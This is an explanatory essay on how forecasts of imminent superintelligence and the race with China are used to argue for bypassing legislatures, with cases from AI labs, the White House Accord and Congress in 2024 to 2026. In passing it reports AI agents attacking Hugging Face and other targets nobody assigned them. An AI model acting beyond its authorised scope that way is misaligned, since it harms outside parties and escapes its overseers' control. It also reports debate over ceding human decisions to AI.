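# How claims of imminent superintelligence are used to justify bypassing deliberative institutions

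## What is the argument from urgency, and what counts as bypassing deliberation?

On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact on AI safety that President Donald Trump called "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described it as formalized industry self-regulation. The same day, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that senators might not even manage to introduce a joint safety bill before the November election.

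Several important decisions about AI, like this one, have come from outside the bodies that ordinarily make law. Defenders of such decisions often argue that very powerful AI is close, or that a rival is close to it, and that legislatures and public hearings take years, so somebody has to decide now. This is the argument from urgency, the claim that because little time is left, a decision should go ahead without the usual procedure. It is made both by people who want AI built faster and by people who want it slowed.

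### The terms

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. But an executive order that Trump signed on the day of the Accord directs the federal government to write "Super Intelligence" where it used to write "AI", so the capitalized phrase in a US government document may refer to ordinary software.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a lower bar than superintelligence. It usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as skilled humans, but definitions vary. *AGI and Democracy* (Lazar and Pascal, 2023) sets the level at the median human across every cognitive function, and quotes OpenAI's shorter definition, systems "generally smarter than humans". *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (Lindsay, 2025) found some definitions that require only economically useful abilities and others that describe a new form of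 life. A timeline is a forecast of when a given level of AI will arrive, so two people who both expect "AGI by 2028" may be forecasting different levels of AI.

Race framing describes AI development as a contest with a rival, usually China, in which coming second is a grave loss.

A deliberative institution is a body or procedure that must hear reasons and objections in public before a binding decision. Examples include legislatures and the planning hearings a town holds before a company builds a data center. Agency rulemaking also qualifies, because officials publish a draft rule and must consider public comments. Bypassing such an institution means making a decision elsewhere that it would ordinarily make, or keeping the institution but removing its hearing, vote or consultation.

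### The argument, premise by premise

Written out in full, the argument runs like this:

1. The capability is near.
2. Being late or unprepared would bring a grave loss that nobody could reverse.
3. Ordinary procedure takes longer than the time left.
4. The proposed decision-maker will act competently and in the public interest.
5. Therefore that decision-maker should decide now, without the ordinary procedure.

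An advocate of speed might argue from urgency that China will have superintelligence in two years, that second place is permanent, that permits for power plants take five years, and that the president should therefore waive the permits. An advocate of a halt might use the same form of argument to say that the laboratories will have superintelligence in two years, that extinction is permanent, that a treaty takes ten years, and that an agency should therefore stop the training of new models tomorrow.

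Any of the premises can be false while the others are true. If the capability is fifteen years away, there is time to pass a statute, however terrible the danger. If it arrives next year but a country that comes second can catch up within months, being late is a disadvantage but hardly a catastrophe. Race framing matters so much to the argument because it implies that a country that falls behind cannot catch up.

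The claim that procedure is too slow can conflate different obstacles. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, wrote in mid-September that the window for Congress to act on AI before the midterm elections was "essentially shut". An election calendar is a different obstacle from a procedure with too many steps, and so is disagreement among legislators. Shorter hearings would help with a long procedure but would not resolve a disagreement, and an official who bypasses a divided legislature settles the dispute in favor of one side.

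The remaining premise, which advocates seldom state, is that the decision-maker is competent and acting in good faith. Someone can be right about when superintelligence will arrive and how dangerous it will be, and still be the wrong person to hold power. On the day of the Accord, OpenAI was one of the companies that had just promised to police themselves. Basu notes a New York Times report from the same day that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

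Even an accurate forecast about AI provides no information about the judgment or motives of a president, a laboratory head or a campaigner. If anything, a short timeline makes it harder to choose who should decide, since there will be less time to correct that person's mistakes. Nor does a short timeline by itself settle what role the public should have. Someone could conclude from it that the public must stand aside, but Lazar and Pascal start from the developers' own belief that AGI is two to five years away and conclude that the public must take control of the agenda now or lose the chance.

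Even if all its premises are true, an argument that the legislature has no time to act supports emergency powers only until the legislature can act.

### The forms that a bypass takes

The most familiar form of bypass is executive action in place of a statute, where a president or minister decides by order what a legislature would ordinarily settle by vote. Legislatures often delegate powers in advance, and an order that stays within such a delegation is not a bypass, because it rests on the legislature's own decision. The problem arises when an order stretches an old statute to cover a question the legislature never debated.

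An AI provision attached to an unrelated bill is harder to classify. Legislators do vote on it, but as part of a defense budget or spending package that they would find very hard to reject, and the provision may get no separate hearing.

Preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, can be deliberative. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would override state AI laws, but would also place a duty of care on AI firms (a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against causing harm) and let the federal government block unsafe models. The draft would replace one set of rules with another. Preemption that puts nothing in place of state laws is different, because state legislatures can no longer decide the question and no other body takes it up. A state-law moratorium, which bans states from making or enforcing AI laws for a set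 number of years, has this effect if Congress adds no rules of its own. Such a moratorium is distinct from a development pause, which halts or limits the building of more capable AI.

Voluntary agreements can also replace law. The companies that accept the terms help to write them, and nobody else has a right to be heard. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Whether the Accord bypasses deliberation depends partly on what follows it. Its text mentions future "laws or regulations", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", but according to Basu, Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the job as done. The Accord is also an impure example of the argument from urgency, because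 Trump presented it as proof that the industry could govern itself, which would be a reason to leave Congress out even if there were plenty of time.

Officials can bypass a deliberative institution without abolishing it, by limiting the time or information people have to respond. If they cut the consultation on a long technical proposal from the usual two months to a week, the people who respond are those who already employ lawyers. If they keep the matter secret, people who would have objected never learn about it. Secrecy is sometimes justified, since a public hearing on how to attack a power grid would be reckless. Even then, a closed committee with the power to refuse approval offers some check.

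Unilateral decisions by companies fit the definition least well. When a laboratory trains a more capable model, often no law gives the decision to a public body, so the company has not skipped a required step. Lazar and Pascal nevertheless call it "self-evidently undemocratic" for a few firms to pursue such a transformative technology on their own authority. They may well be right that a public body ought to make the decision, but that is a different charge from evading a procedure that already exists.

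Acting fast within an institution differs from all of these. In September 2026 the Republican senator John Kennedy asked for unanimous consent to advance his AI Emergency Button Act, a "kill switch" bill, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Unanimous consent lets the Senate skip debate and a recorded vote if no senator objects. The Senate blocked the request. About two weeks later a Republican objection stopped an AI safety bill from Senator Mark Warner, as Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*. Both senators wanted to move quickly, but they asked people who could refuse and did. A workable test for telling haste from bypass is whether those with the authority to refuse had the chance to do so while it could still change the outcome.

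### How an issue becomes an emergency

Securitization theory, from international relations, describes how a claim of danger can move an issue out of ordinary politics. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave it its best-known form in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), and the group around them is known as the Copenhagen School. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) lays out the sequence. First, a speaker, usually someone with authority such as a minister or a business leader, declares that something with a claim to survival (a state, an economy, a species) faces an existential threat and that only an extraordinary measure will save it. This declaration is only a "securitizing move". It succeeds if the relevant audience accepts both the threat and the need for the measure, and then governments can do things that normal rules would have prevented.

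The theory treats such a declaration as a speech act, the philosopher J. L. Austin's term for an utterance that performs an action as well as describing it, as "I do" does at a wedding. In an earlier chapter, *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), Wæver argued that when a state's representative calls a development a security problem, they claim "a special right" to use whatever means will block it. He added that power holders can always try to securitize an issue to gain control over it.

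When the argument is applied to AI, the speaker may be a laboratory's chief executive or a senator, the threatened object may be American primacy or the human species, and the measure may be a waived environmental review or a ban on large training runs. The audience has little basis for judging the threat. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) argues that abstract threats meet little resistance where people have no direct experience to contradict them, and nobody in 2025 had any experience of AGI. The public has since had more evidence, including what Basu calls the most alarming run of AI safety failures yet, but a model that hacks is still some way from the superintelligence that the largest claims describe.

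The least developed part of securitization theory is its account of who the audience is and what counts as the audience's acceptance. *'Securitization' revisited*, a review of the literature, separates moral support from a formal mandate such as a legislature's vote. Its example is the British decision to invade Iraq in 2003, where Tony Blair failed to persuade the public but won the vote in Parliament. The case for war rested on weapons of mass destruction that did not exist. So a legislature can debate and vote on a securitized issue, without being bypassed, and still approve action based on a false claim of threat.

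Securitization theory can tell us little about whether a threat is real, so using it to debunk threats would be a mistake. Its founders generally preferred to return issues to normal politics, but some critics reply that the climate crisis, for example, is dire enough that governments should securitize it. Calling a warning about superintelligence a securitizing move describes what the speaker is asking for, and the warning could still be correct.

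The argument from urgency raises an older question about who gets to say that an emergency exists. The German jurist Carl Schmitt, who sided with the Nazis after 1933, gave a stark answer in 1922. Philosophy Now's *Carl Schmitt* quotes it as "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt* (2010) reconstructs his reasoning. Laws presuppose normal conditions. No legislator can foresee every emergency or list the means it will require, so the law can at best name the person who decides. Because no legal standard binds that decision, that person also decides what counts as an exception.

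If a few companies hold the best evidence that superintelligence is near, they have a large say in deciding whether there is an emergency. A government that acts on what they report has handed them part of the decision that Schmitt thought mattered most.

The liberal objection is that law can govern emergencies too. A constitution can set conditions for declaring an emergency and limits on what officials may do during one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that even the Roman dictator held delegated power for a limited time, to defend an existing constitution. In the passage that opens *The Ethics of Emergency*, Machiavelli wanted a republic to have a legal remedy for every emergency, because breaking the laws for good ends sets a precedent for breaking them for bad ones.

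Dyzenhaus takes this furthest in *The Constitution of Law*, arguing that the rule of law should govern responses to emergencies "real or alleged". He distinguishes a legal black hole, where no law applies, from a grey hole, where the form of legality remains but protects nobody. He worries most about judges helping to create grey holes, because a government can use the appearance of legality to claim legitimacy. A public consultation on AI rules that officials have already finalized would be a small grey hole. *The compulsion of legality* (2009) examines the position of the legal scholar Oren Gross, who concedes more to Schmitt. Gross would let officials step outside the law in an extreme case if they do so openly and answer to the public afterwards.

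### What deliberation is for, and what it costs

Deliberation exposes errors because people who draft a measure are badly placed to see its flaws, and a hearing makes them answer someone who has a reason to look for them. This works only if objectors can see the evidence. Their lack of access was part of what went wrong over Iraq, and it is also a difficulty with AI, where a company may own the evidence.

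Deliberation also gives decisions legitimacy. People who lose a vote after a fair hearing have some reason to accept the result. Dyzenhaus holds that an exercise of public power is authoritative only if officials can justify it by the principles of the rule of law. Officials are unlikely to have good justifications ready if they never have to give them.

Lazar and Pascal put most weight on the consent of those affected. They argue that building AGI is a choice that will affect everyone, and that a few people at very few companies are currently making it. They don't think it is enough for laboratories to invite public input, because the laboratories still set the agenda and decide where input is welcome. In their view, democratic control would include deciding whether to build AGI at all, and they cite human cloning as a technology that societies chose to hold back.

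Deliberation has real drawbacks, of which delay is only the most obvious. Hearings favor organized groups with staff and money. Public argument can reveal weaknesses to attackers. Rules that protect minorities let one determined senator stop a bill that most colleagues might support. And laboratories keep building while legislators deliberate about AI, so conditions change before a slow procedure produces an answer. Lazar and Pascal, who want more democracy in these decisions, say that societies are already making the choice about AGI by default. That is a stronger reason to want a fast legislature than to do without one.

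### Who gains from the warning

Some critics think that talk of AGI and superintelligence is itself a bid for power. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan argues that technology executives who warn of catastrophe while racing to build the systems they warn about have cast themselves as humanity's reluctant guardians, and that "by claiming unique responsibility, they deflect democratic oversight". He observes that a forecast of five to twenty years is near enough to justify huge investment now but far enough away to put off accountability, and that earlier forecasters kept postponing the date. Meanwhile, attention shifts away from harms that people already suffer, such as algorithmic surveillance in warehouses.

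Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, calls this pattern "deep hype", the promise that civilization will be transformed at some unspecified time. Such a promise is almost impossible to check in the present, whereas ordinary hype is about a product that can soon be tested. He argues that deep hype presents regulation as obsolete and private companies as the rightful stewards of the future. Lindsay argues that there are financial interests on both sides of the policy dispute, since AI firms call for safety rules that would burden smaller competitors and defense contractors profit from the prospect of a Chinese victory.

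A related complaint is that describing AI systems as autonomous lets companies avoid responsibility under ordinary law. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) cites a hacking incident at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. It argues that talk of "rogue" agents made OpenAI's security failures look like unpredictable behavior, when familiar doctrines of corporate responsibility and product safety would have covered them.

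A warning can serve the speaker and still be true. Basu reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus for investors laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and also warned that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A skeptic can read the warning as salesmanship, though companies also disclose dangers in a prospectus so that shareholders cannot later accuse them of hiding anything. Neither motive affects whether the danger exists. Lindsay put the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at approximately zero. AI's progress during 2026 has made that judgment very hard to sustain, but it doesn't weaken his observations about who profits from the fear.

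A speaker's motives affect how far to trust their word, so the critics have a good case for demanding evidence about timelines from people who don't stand to gain. Their case is even stronger against the premise that the proposed decision-maker will act in the public interest. Outsiders can eventually check a forecast against events, but a correct forecast doesn't show that the person asking for exceptional power will use it well. When that person is also vouching for their own conduct, someone else must be able to refuse the request.

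## How have AI laboratories and their staff argued from short timelines?

### From the Charter to the extinction statement

In 2015, some months before he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought almost definitely not, and that if it was going to happen anyway, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He also raised the idea of "a Manhattan Project for AI". The email is an early example of framing AI development as a race, with an American company as the rival. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which protests OpenAI's plans to restructure, reprints it.

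OpenAI's Charter of April 2018 treated a short timeline as a reason for a laboratory to give up the lead. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised that if another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. But OpenAI would judge for itself whether a rival was close enough and careful enough, and nobody outside OpenAI could enforce the promise.

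OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* still cited the clause in 2023, along with a hope for "a global conversation" about how to govern such systems. OpenAI's April 2026 principles left the commitment out, according to Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*. By then Dario Amodei of Anthropic was writing that AI of roughly this level could be one or two years away, so OpenAI dropped the commitment just as the condition that would trigger it was getting closer.

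In May 2023 Altman warned Congress about AI and proposed that a new federal agency license systems above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke those licenses. Critics suspected that licensing would favor the companies best able to afford it. Six days later Altman and his colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that it was conceivable that AI would exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years. They wanted an international inspectorate modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

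At the end of that month the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it, as did hundreds of researchers. The statement contains no timeline, no measure and no decision-maker. In the Copenhagen School's terms it is half a securitizing move, since it identifies a threat to survival without proposing extraordinary measures. These omissions probably made it easier to sign, and they left the signatories free to attach whatever measures they liked later.

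Amodei was more specific when he testified to the Senate that July. He warned that within two or three years AI might enable many more people to carry out large biological attacks, and he asked for testing and auditing of models. In 2023, then, the laboratories' leaders were mostly asking legislators to act.

### Aschenbrenner's route from trend lines to a government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI smarter than people, until the company fired him in April 2024. Two months later he published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays.

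He starts with the progress from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-4 in 2023, which he likens to that from a preschooler to a smart high-schooler. Computing power for training had been growing roughly threefold a year, and better algorithms were getting about threefold more out of the same computing power each year. Together, these give a roughly tenfold annual gain in what he calls effective compute. He adds the gains from "unhobbling", meaning changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as giving a chatbot tools and time to reason. He argues that if the trends hold for another four years, AI should make a second jump of the same size by 2027, reaching the level of an AI researcher. He wrote that expecting this "just requires believing in straight lines on a graph".

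Once AI can do an AI researcher's job, a laboratory can run an enormous number of copies. Aschenbrenner thinks these copies could make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less, which would produce superintelligence before 2030.

He also expects superintelligence to give its owner a decisive military advantage, so even a lead of months could matter. He says American laboratories protected their secrets so badly that China could steal the key algorithms and the models. A two-year lead, he argues, would give a country time to stop and fix a safety problem, which a two-month lead would not.

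He concludes that no startup can handle all this, and that by 2027 or 2028 the US government will be running a project to build superintelligence, with the leading researchers working in secure facilities. He calls this claim "not normative, but descriptive", although he plainly also thinks the government should do it.

Each step of the argument is weaker than the one before. Computing power has measurably grown, and it is reasonable to expect that growth to continue. The claim that a lead of a few months would be decisive is a guess about a kind of war nobody has fought. The last step also leaves open which part of the government should decide. Aschenbrenner trusts an elected government, with constitutional checks and an established chain of command, more than he trusts the chief executive of a company. That is a fair point against the companies, but many of those checks depend on somebody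 seeing what the project is doing, and the secrecy he wants would prevent the public and most legislators from seeing it.

He was blunter about ordinary procedure when discussing electricity supply. He wrote that permits and environmental reviews stretch projects from a few years to a decade, and that "we don't have that kind of time". He also founded an investment firm focused on AGI, so he has a financial stake in the forecast.

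### Chips, permits and state laws

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei wrote that "powerful AI" could arrive as early as 2026. He meant something between AGI and superintelligence, a system smarter than Nobel laureates in most fields that can run as millions of copies. He wanted a coalition of democracies to take the lead in the race to build it by securing the supply of chips and keeping them from adversaries, and then to offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for support.

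In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap model that came close to the best American ones, and many commentators took it as proof that US chip controls had failed. Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that they had not. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything in 2026 or 2027, and thought it would take millions of chips to build. If China could not get them, the United States and its allies might gain a lasting lead, because AI would help to build better AI. He asked the government to tighten and enforce the controls. Congress has delegated that power to the executive, in a statute that lets officials change the rules without the usual public comment. His request therefore did not bypass any institution, but it concerned an area where the public already has little say.

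The two companies' requests diverged in March 2025, when both answered a White House call for comments on its planned AI Action Plan. OpenAI wrote that America's lead over China "is not wide and is narrowing". It asked for relief from the 781 AI bills it counted in state legislatures, in exchange for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. It also asked the federal government to protect the training of models on copyrighted work as fair use, and warned that if Chinese developers had free access to data and American ones did not, "the race for AI is effectively over". Courts were then considering whether such training was fair use, in cases where OpenAI was a defendant. OpenAI also wanted special economic zones where companies could get permits for power plants and data centers faster.

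Anthropic predicted that powerful AI would arrive in late 2026 or early 2027. It asked for 50 gigawatts of new power for the industry by 2027, faster permits to make that possible, and tighter chip controls. It also wanted the government to keep and strengthen its capacity to test models for national security risks. It did not ask the government to override state law or rule on copyright.

OpenAI and Anthropic both wanted to shorten the reviews in which local residents can object to a power line, and Anthropic's deadline for its 50 gigawatts left very little time for objections. Only OpenAI asked the federal government to set aside state AI legislation and replace it with a voluntary arrangement.

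In 2023, OpenAI's Altman proposed licensing powerful AI models, but in May 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before such models were released would be "disastrous" for America's lead. By then he was predicting AGI "during this president's term", as Not For Private Gain quotes him.

In June 2025, when Congress was considering a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, Amodei used a short timeline for the opposite purpose, to argue against stopping states from legislating. In a *New York Times* essay he called the moratorium "far too blunt an instrument", because AI could change the world fundamentally within two years and nobody could know what rules the states would need in ten.

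### The requests of 2026

Amodei's January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, was much darker in tone than his proposals would suggest. He judged the world to be "considerably closer to real danger" than it had been three years before (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) highlighted his fear of Chinese "AI-enabled authoritarianism" and his admission that "the next tier of risk is actually AI companies themselves". Yet he wanted governments to begin with light rules that make developers disclose their safety practices. In extracts collected by Lockwood, he warned that overly prescriptive laws could waste time on "safety theater". He called the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable" because authoritarian countries would carry on.

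By June, Amodei was asking for binding law. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. He expected "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" if AI kept improving at the same rate for only another year or two, while Congress can take several years to act. He wrote that the world now had to activate "a slow and rickety policy apparatus".

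This is a plain statement of the premise that procedure is too slow, but Amodei asked Congress to pass a law modeled on aviation safety rather than concluding that somebody should decide without Congress. Independent experts would test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release. He wanted safeguards against political favoritism in the use of that power, and he conceded that legislatures are often slow for good reasons.

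He explained the change by saying that earlier evidence had been too thin. In 2023 and 2024, he said, nobody knew what form the risks would take, so detailed rules would probably have missed them, and transparency was all that seemed achievable. Then Anthropic's Mythos Preview model showed that AI could threaten the security of banks and infrastructure. On medicine, though, he used the same forecast to ask for less procedure. Drug approval typically takes seven or eight years, and he feared that regulators would delay the many AI-designed treatments he expected.

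Anthropic's research institute raised the possibility of a coordinated slowdown because AI was doing more and more of the work of building its successors. In July, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other laboratories published a letter saying that society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece 2026). According to Vanderpool (2026), the signatories described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the government to support a global effort.

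Amodei joined them on September 12, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Amodei, 2026). He reported that AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and other targets that nobody had told them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar faults could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage.

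That forecast doesn't depend on superintelligence. It concerns a specific kind of harm within a set period, so events can disprove it much sooner than they could disprove a prediction about the end of the decade.

His plan had three parts. Laboratories would give outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, the same kind of access as employees, and Anthropic immediately committed to this. Companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law prevented this. Democratic governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, also called for a national testing law with the power to block unsafe models (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*).

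Most arguments from urgency hold that there is no time for deliberation. Amodei wanted to slow AI partly to give the public that time, and wrote that "society must have a say in how this technology is used". He said he had dismissed earlier calls for a pause because the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them, whereas an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. This doesn't answer his own objection from January that China would carry on regardless. His answer to that seems to be chip controls, which would preserve a lead large enough for American companies to give up some of it by slowing down.

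Altman agreed the same day that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised evaluators similar access. Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Hassabis also responded in public. The Irish Times' *OpenAI boss and Elon Musk back calls to put brakes* (2026) presented the episode as rival leaders uniting behind an appeal.

With no federal law in place by November, Amodei (2026) outlined one in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would impose "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. He still thought a complete development pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Ten months earlier, however, he had warned legislators against doing too much.

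### Who should set the pace?

Dave Karpf, who teaches at George Washington University and often analyses technology executives' manifestos, believes that Amodei means what he writes. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to Amodei being the one to decide. He argues that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow, and that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public" when the company was preparing to sell shares and telling investors of a $30 trillion market.

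Karpf's best evidence concerns the embedded evaluators, whom Amodei had compared to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Those supervisors have an effect because the law requires their presence and the government can impose heavy fines. An evaluator would be at Anthropic by invitation, working beside far better-paid people with the same skills, and might well hope to be hired. Karpf thinks the closer precedent is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron.

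He goes too far in claiming that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. In June Amodei had asked for the government to have the power to block models, and the September essay called on governments to require the evaluators at other companies. But the objection holds until such a law exists, because Anthropic can withdraw whatever it has offered. It also holds for the drafting of the law, and safety advocates judged the bill that leaked from Anthropic in October weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

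David Sacks, who had been the White House's AI czar until March and still chaired the president's council of science advisers, replied that if Anthropic and OpenAI wanted to slow down, they should go ahead, since they *are* the frontier. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, quotes his demand that they stop asking for a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". He also rejected any approval process, because he thought product liability and the market already disciplined the companies. He told CBS News that the wider alarm was "becoming a panic", in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

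Sacks had a point that a company which sincerely believes its next model could help to bring down the internet does not need a law to delay it. OpenAI had already said in August that it would slow work on its Astra model over cybersecurity concerns. But Sacks did not address the problem the employees had described in July, that a laboratory which slows down alone loses ground to those that don't. Product liability is also poorly suited to catastrophes, because courts award damages after the harm, and no company could pay for a large enough catastrophe. And his answer would give the public no more say than before, because the companies would still decide how fast to go, but without his help in agreeing on a pace.

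The appeal came closest to a bypass in antitrust law. Each laboratory may slow down on its own, but an agreement among competitors to hold back their products could break the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), by the legal writer Nicholas Felstead, had raised this problem in June. Amodei acknowledged that some safety conversations would need a narrow waiver. Two days after his essay, Altman announced that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or legislation. The next day his policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

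On September 18 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that their complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and does not allege that the safety fears are fake. The plaintiffs claim that the companies made an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The companies may have a good defense, since working together on safety research is not the same as agreeing to sell worse products. Amodei's request was hasty, but it left Congress able to refuse a waiver, whereas Altman's announcement bypassed Congress by not waiting for one. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, thought even Amodei's request was "a ruse".

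The speakers' interests give some grounds for this suspicion. Anthropic was a major customer of Musk's data centers when he endorsed Amodei. Chip controls, which Amodei has consistently wanted, also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya, whom Berkowitz quotes, accused Amodei of trying to "stop open source" and concentrate power in his own company.

In a reply preserved by The Code, Anthropic's side argues that its proposals favor challengers. The California transparency law it supported exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue, and its preferred form of pacing would restrain only the very best models. This is a decent answer to the charge of squeezing out small firms, but it is in tension with Amodei's assurance that a coordinated slowdown would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A limit that binds all the leaders at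 once protects each from being overtaken by the others.

The case for keeping ahead of China has drawn less scrutiny than the case for slowing down, even though Amodei's plan depends on both. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he objects that Amodei never explains which capabilities a country must lead in, by how much, or how a slightly better model would produce military domination. If AI may escape human control, as Amodei warns, it isn't obvious that the leading country would control it.

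### The dispute over ceding decisions to AI

In November the argument over who should decide grew to include whether people should decide at all. On the 25th, Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (2026) that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to give superintelligent AI decision-making power, and think this would be right in many cases. Axios also cited earlier comments by Amodei about entrusting life-critical decisions to AI. Altman and Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, each argued publicly for human control without mentioning Anthropic, a competitor. Anthropic responded that it trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight.

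Newsweek reported Amodei's denial in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026), but Axios did not withdraw its report. Amodei called it "absurd" to think he wanted people to surrender their free will, and he insisted that democratic processes must govern AI. He considered letting AI complete a task, such as driving a car, quite different from letting it govern society.

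Some employees' beliefs are not company policy. Amodei's distinction is clear enough for cars, but less clear for an AI system that decides benefit claims or selects military targets, because those tasks are exercises of public power. Officials who hand over such work will often do so for speed, and will then struggle to review the decisions as fast as the system makes them.

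## How has the race with China been used in Congress?

### From one race to two

In fall 2016, six years before ChatGPT came out, Ted Cruz chaired the Senate subcommittee that oversaw AI. He opened a hearing on the technology by warning against "ceding leadership" in it to China, Russia and other governments. Doing so, he said, would put the United States at a technological disadvantage and could gravely harm national security, according to Roll Call's *Winning the AI 'arms race' holds appeal for both parties*. The race was then a reason for Congress to pay attention to AI, but it wasn't tied to any particular measure.

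In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, opened the recommendations in its annual report with a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. It wanted Congress to let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and to have the Pentagon give the project's supplies top priority. This was not a proposal to bypass Congress, since it asked Congress to legislate. But multiyear contracts would have weakened Congress's control over the program, because Congress controls programs largely by deciding each year whether to keep paying for them.

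On June 25, 2025, Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who had worked on AI policy, told the House select committee on China that the United States was in two races. The first was with China for commercial, economic and military advantage. He wanted to win it through deregulation and much faster military adoption, with steps that had taken months or years cut to days. The second was a race toward superintelligence, which he described as humanity against time and its own creation. He thought that race could be "only survived", and he proposed a narrow dialogue with Beijing and perhaps a treaty, if the two sides could find a way to verify it.

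Beall's distinction between the commercial race and the race to superintelligence undercuts a common argument from urgency. If nobody can control superintelligence, a country gains nothing by building it first, and the danger is no reason to waive a permit. Waiving the permit might still help in the commercial race, but a country can probably recover from second place there. Members of Congress have mostly continued to treat the two as a single race, citing the stakes of superintelligence to justify measures suited to commercial competition.

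Members of Congress disagree about what the race requires. In January 2026 Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said there was an "AI arms race with China" while his committee considered a bill to let the president waive some environmental requirements for mineral refineries. Another Republican, Andy Barr, pointed to China's new coal plants and called for more American coal. That same month Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, used the race to attack the administration for letting China buy certain AI chips. Brian Mast, the committee's Republican chairman, cited the race in support of a bill that would require some chips to carry a mechanism to verify their location.

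The two sides of the dispute over chips disagree about how to win. One would deny China the technology, and the other would sell it American products so that it comes to depend on them. Both assume that the United States must stay ahead, so that assumption is no reason to choose one over the other. Joe Khawam, a former State Department attorney, told Roll Call that the competition is real but that people use the story to "unlock" other policies, including preemption and faster construction, which need to stand on their own merits. Even a Republican congressman, Blake Moore, worried in January that talk of the race had become commonplace without a strategy to go with it.

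### The ten-year moratorium

The most ambitious of those policies was a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. In May 2025 House Republicans put it in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a huge package of tax cuts and spending changes, and sent the bill through a special procedure called budget reconciliation.

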